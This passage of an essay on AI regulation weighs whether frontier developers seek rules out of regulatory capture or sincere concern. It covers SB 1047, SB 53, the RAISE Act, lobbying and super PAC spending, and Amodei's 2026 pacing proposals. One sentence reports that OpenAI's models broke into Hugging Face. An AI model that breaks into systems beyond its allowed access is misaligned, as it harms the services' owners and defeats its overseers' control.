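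If the problem is that unelected executives hold this power at all, asking Anthropic to drop its limits doesn't solve it, because the company could restore them later. A law on when the military may let AI choose targets or combine citizens' records would bind every developer, whatever its own policy. It would also bind Hegseth and his successors, whereas a company's terms of service bind them only as long as the government wants that company's product.

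## Whether companies seek regulation for their own advantage

A law that bound every developer would take some decisions about dangerous AI away from company executives. But the companies lobby on AI laws, and some critics say the largest developers want strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Others make nearly the opposite accusation, that the companies publicly ask for rules while privately working to weaken them.

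### Capture and rivals' costs

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or firm shapes rules to serve itself rather than the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). A favorable rule may be worth millions to each company in an industry while costing each citizen a few cents, so the companies lobby hard and the citizens barely notice. Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. States tended to allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned trucks, and where rail journeys were so long that trucks posed little threat to the railroads.

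Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, argued in 1983 that self-interested lobbyists do best when they have sincere allies. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported it on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked it because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023, casting safety advocates as the Baptists and the heads of big AI companies as the bootleggers. These categories are hard to apply to Anthropic, because the same people may sincerely want regulation for safety reasons and also stand to profit from it.

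A company can gain from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule costs its rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a law requires audits and paperwork that cost any company $10 million a year. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue, roughly what Anthropic will earn in 2026, would spend 0.02 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $500 million would spend 2 percent.

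Legislators can change this result by exempting some companies. The table shows the $10 million as a share of revenue under three versions of the law. The computing threshold is 10^26 operations, which only the largest training runs have reached.

| Company | Law covers everyone | Only revenue above $500 million | Only models above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $50 billion, trains frontier models | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
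| Earns $500 million, makes small custom models | 2% | Exempt | Exempt |
| Earns $50 million, has trained one frontier model | 20% | Exempt | 20% |

A law with a revenue threshold burdens only large companies, which is the opposite of what the theory of regulatory capture predicts. A computing threshold exempts most small companies but not a new frontier developer with few sales, the kind of rival an established company has most reason to fear. A computing threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, unless legislators raise it.

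### Four proposed laws

The largest developers had a chance to support strict rules in California, New York and Washington. The table compares what Anthropic and OpenAI asked for with the outcome.

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | What changed | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for major changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Legislators dropped a new state agency and most penalties before harm occurs | Nobody, because the governor vetoed it |
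| California's SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it three weeks before it became law | Asked the state to accept European or federal agreements as compliance | Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits | Developers above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Criticized its fines, then welcomed the final version | Welcomed the final version | The governor secured fines a tenth as large and the removal of a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, from 2027 |
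| Federal ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws (2025) | Opposed it | Had asked for federal rules to override state ones | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 | Nobody |

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it ignored smaller models, which might be just as dangerous in some settings. Exempting small companies counters the charge that regulation serves large ones, but it leaves some dangers uncovered.

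In 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that the RAISE Act's multimillion-dollar fines could threaten smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, replied that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing for their largest training runs. The bill therefore posed no threat to ordinary startups. But a company can spend $100 million on computing and earn very little, so a smaller frontier developer could have had trouble paying the fines. The final version's revenue threshold removed that problem.

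In June 2025 Anthropic proposed its own federal transparency standard as an alternative to the ten-year ban. Dario Amodei called the ban too blunt and argued that state laws should be narrow and that a federal standard could later replace them. A month later the company suggested covering developers with about $100 million in revenue, a fifth of California's threshold, or about $1 billion in annual spending on research and equipment. For a company with $100 million in revenue, the $10 million compliance cost would be a tenth of revenue, which gives the capture theory some support. But Anthropic offered the numbers as examples, and it endorsed SB 53 with the higher threshold.

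### How SB 53 makes a promise enforceable

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to write, publish, and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a company breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This closes part of the gap in consumer and securities law, because the state only has to show that the company didn't follow its framework, not that it deceived anyone.

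If a company's framework says that an outside group will test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and the company releases a model without that test, the attorney general can now sue. Before 2026, critics could only complain. The company can change the framework to drop the test, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Companies still decide what to promise, and vague promises are harder to break, so the law may discourage the precise commitments that would be most useful to enforce. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so breaching the policy does not automatically break the law. The fine is also small, as Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

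The wording of a company's safety framework matters in practice. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said it had complied because the passage applied only to models that combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had written an ambiguous sentence that allowed both readings.

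SB 53 may help Anthropic by requiring what it already did, a subtler advantage than burdening startups. Complying took Anthropic little extra work, while rivals with less extensive policies had more to do. Critics of company policies also object that laws based on them leave out stronger options, such as a regulator that sets the standards itself. However, legislators could hardly have made compliance much easier for Anthropic's competitors without making the law pointless.

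### The complaint that companies weaken the rules

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models. This proposal probably fit Stigler's theory best, because a license requirement can keep new companies out altogether. The next month *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act, arguing that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk. Two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". A company trying to shut out competitors would have had little reason to abandon licensing.

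Anthropic's record has a similar gap. Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that the law should require testing and audits of powerful models. A year later, Anthropic asked California to remove SB 1047's new agency and to let the state penalize developers only when a catastrophe had happened or was about to. It argued that safety practices were still too new for fixed standards, and that its own policy had proved ambiguous the first time it was used. That was a real difficulty, but a rule enforced this late does little to prevent the first catastrophe, and Amodei had not suggested to senators that audits would have to wait.

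Anthropic also wanted to delete a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who buy huge amounts of computing power, which it said duplicated federal rules. The requirement would have burdened Amazon, Anthropic's investor and supplier, more than Anthropic itself. By one critic's count, the final bill met five of Anthropic's nine requests in full and three in part, but the company didn't formally endorse it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic of proposing amendments that would send the bill back through more committees, where opponents could kill it.

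The defense is that Anthropic did more for SB 1047 than almost any of its competitors. Leicht's *Anthropic Against Itself* describes it as the only major AI company that didn't reject the bill outright, although Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed it. Leicht says Anthropic usually takes a position between safety groups and the rest of the industry, so legislators see its support as a sign that a proposal isn't too extreme. This also gives Anthropic power to get bills changed, because a bill without its support probably has no support from any large developer.

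OpenAI faced a harsher version of this complaint. Encode, a small group, had campaigned for SB 53. In October 2025 one of its lawyers, Nathan Calvin, said that OpenAI had used its lawsuit with Musk to demand Calvin's private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the demand didn't "seem great".

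### Money in the 2026 elections

Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million. Much larger sums went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers were Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. The group wanted light national rules in place of state laws, and chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. OpenAI said that it was not itself funding the group. Leicht notes that a donation from a company's leader gives the company some plausible deniability. Meta put $65 million into its own groups, which focused on state elections.

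On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. That was less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and about a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised. After the November elections, the news site Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well, though AI seemed to have decided few races.

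Most of this money went to the side opposing regulation, which is hard to explain if all the largest AI companies wanted burdensome rules to protect themselves from startups. A dislike of regulation is a simpler explanation for most of the industry's spending. Anthropic is the exception, and its donation could reflect principle, or a bet that rules were coming anyway and that it would do better under a government it had helped. Leicht mentions the second possibility but finds a real commitment the easier explanation, because Anthropic had already lost favor with the Trump administration over its politics, well before its dispute with the Pentagon.

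### The call to pace AI development

In July 2026 the argument shifted from transparency to the speed of AI research. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the signers worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letter later had 1,171 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan.

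In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to braking a car and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that the driver can't switch off. On this reading, most signers still want better chatbots and faster science.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) called for slower progress in three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, developers in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said he wanted slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from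 the extra time.

He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) focused on the commercial side of the proposal. Karpf agreed that a race for money makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to list its shares. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

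This suspicion has a good economic basis. When competitors agree to produce less, they usually raise prices, and antitrust law forbids most such agreements. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. An agreement to slow the development of dangerous abilities could serve the public and still preserve the market leaders' positions.

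On 29 September the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's October prospectus did not go beyond the evaluators, so investors bought shares in a company that had not promised to slow down unless its rivals did.

At the end of November Amodei turned his call into five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

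- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run after a defined process.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A new, significantly more capable model could not help build its successors until a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days had passed.
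- The law would moderate how fast abilities advance across the whole industry.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait and its delayed training run, which Amodei stressed no incident had forced, go somewhat further than the prospectus suggested. But both steps are small enough for Anthropic to take without losing its place at the frontier.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that other companies made related requests the same day. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Demis Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. A year earlier, Brockman had helped fund the campaign against state AI laws. He may have changed his mind as the technology advanced, or he may prefer one national rule to 50 state ones.

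### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of regulation, especially when each sells a single family of models, while businesses that make many small custom models could not. This is the same argument as in the $10 million example. It would be a strong objection to a law that covered every model, but it is weak against Amodei's proposal, which covers only frontier developers. Sacks could reply that definitions tend to expand once a regulator exists, and some safety advocates do want rules for small models that anyone can download and alter.

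Unlike an audit fee, a waiting period is hardest on the company whose models would otherwise speed up its research the most. Whether it protects the leader depends on how the rule is written. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model on 1 January and a rival finishes an equally good one on 1 April. If both must wait 90 days before using these models to build the next one, Anthropic can start on 1 April and the rival on 30 June, so Anthropic keeps its three-month lead. If the wait applies only to models significantly better than any that already exist, the rival's model is exempt, so both companies can start on 1 April and Anthropic loses its lead.

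In September Sacks had made a different argument, asking why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). They don't need it, as Anthropic's delayed training run shows. But a company that slows down alone can't make its rivals do the same, and the proposals are meant to solve that problem. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". Coxon had given up his unvested shares and damaged the reputation of a company about to go public, so it would have been odd for Anthropic to arrange his resignation.

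Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big business created these rules and doesn't need to capture them. Stigler's theory already covers this case, since he thought industries often seek regulation from the start. Carney's point still matters for reading draft laws, because if the companies wrote the first version, the public should look closely at what they left out.

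The measures against China are the part of Amodei's plan that most clearly raises rivals' costs. He wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from renting data centers remotely, and crack down on the copying of American models through distillation. Anthropic would face weaker competition as a result. But anyone who sincerely wanted American developers to slow down, and feared that China would overtake them, would need similar measures.

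### Evidence that could separate the motives

Many of these facts fit both explanations, and some fit neither very well.

| Observation | Does it fit capture? | Does it fit sincere concern? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic endorses a law that spares small developers its heaviest duties | Poorly, unless the aim is to burden large rivals | Yes |
| Anthropic asks California to drop penalties before harm occurs | Only in the sense of wanting weak rules for itself | Only if it thought the standards premature |
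| Anthropic asks for limits on Chinese competitors | Yes | Yes |
| Amodei asks for a slowdown while his company is ahead | Yes | Yes |
| Amodei asks for government power to block his own company's training | Only if he expects to influence the regulator | Yes |
| OpenAI asks for licensing, then opposes approval before release | Poorly, since licensing would keep rivals out | Poorly, unless its view of the danger changed |

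The bills that Congress considers in 2027 should provide better evidence. The capture theory will look much stronger if Anthropic's lobbyists ask for lower thresholds that would cover small competitors, or for exemptions that only Anthropic could use, and much weaker if they accept a waiting period drafted so that rivals can catch up. Congress could make this easier to judge by requiring companies to publish every amendment they propose, because the public now mostly sees companies' essays rather than the changes they request to bills.
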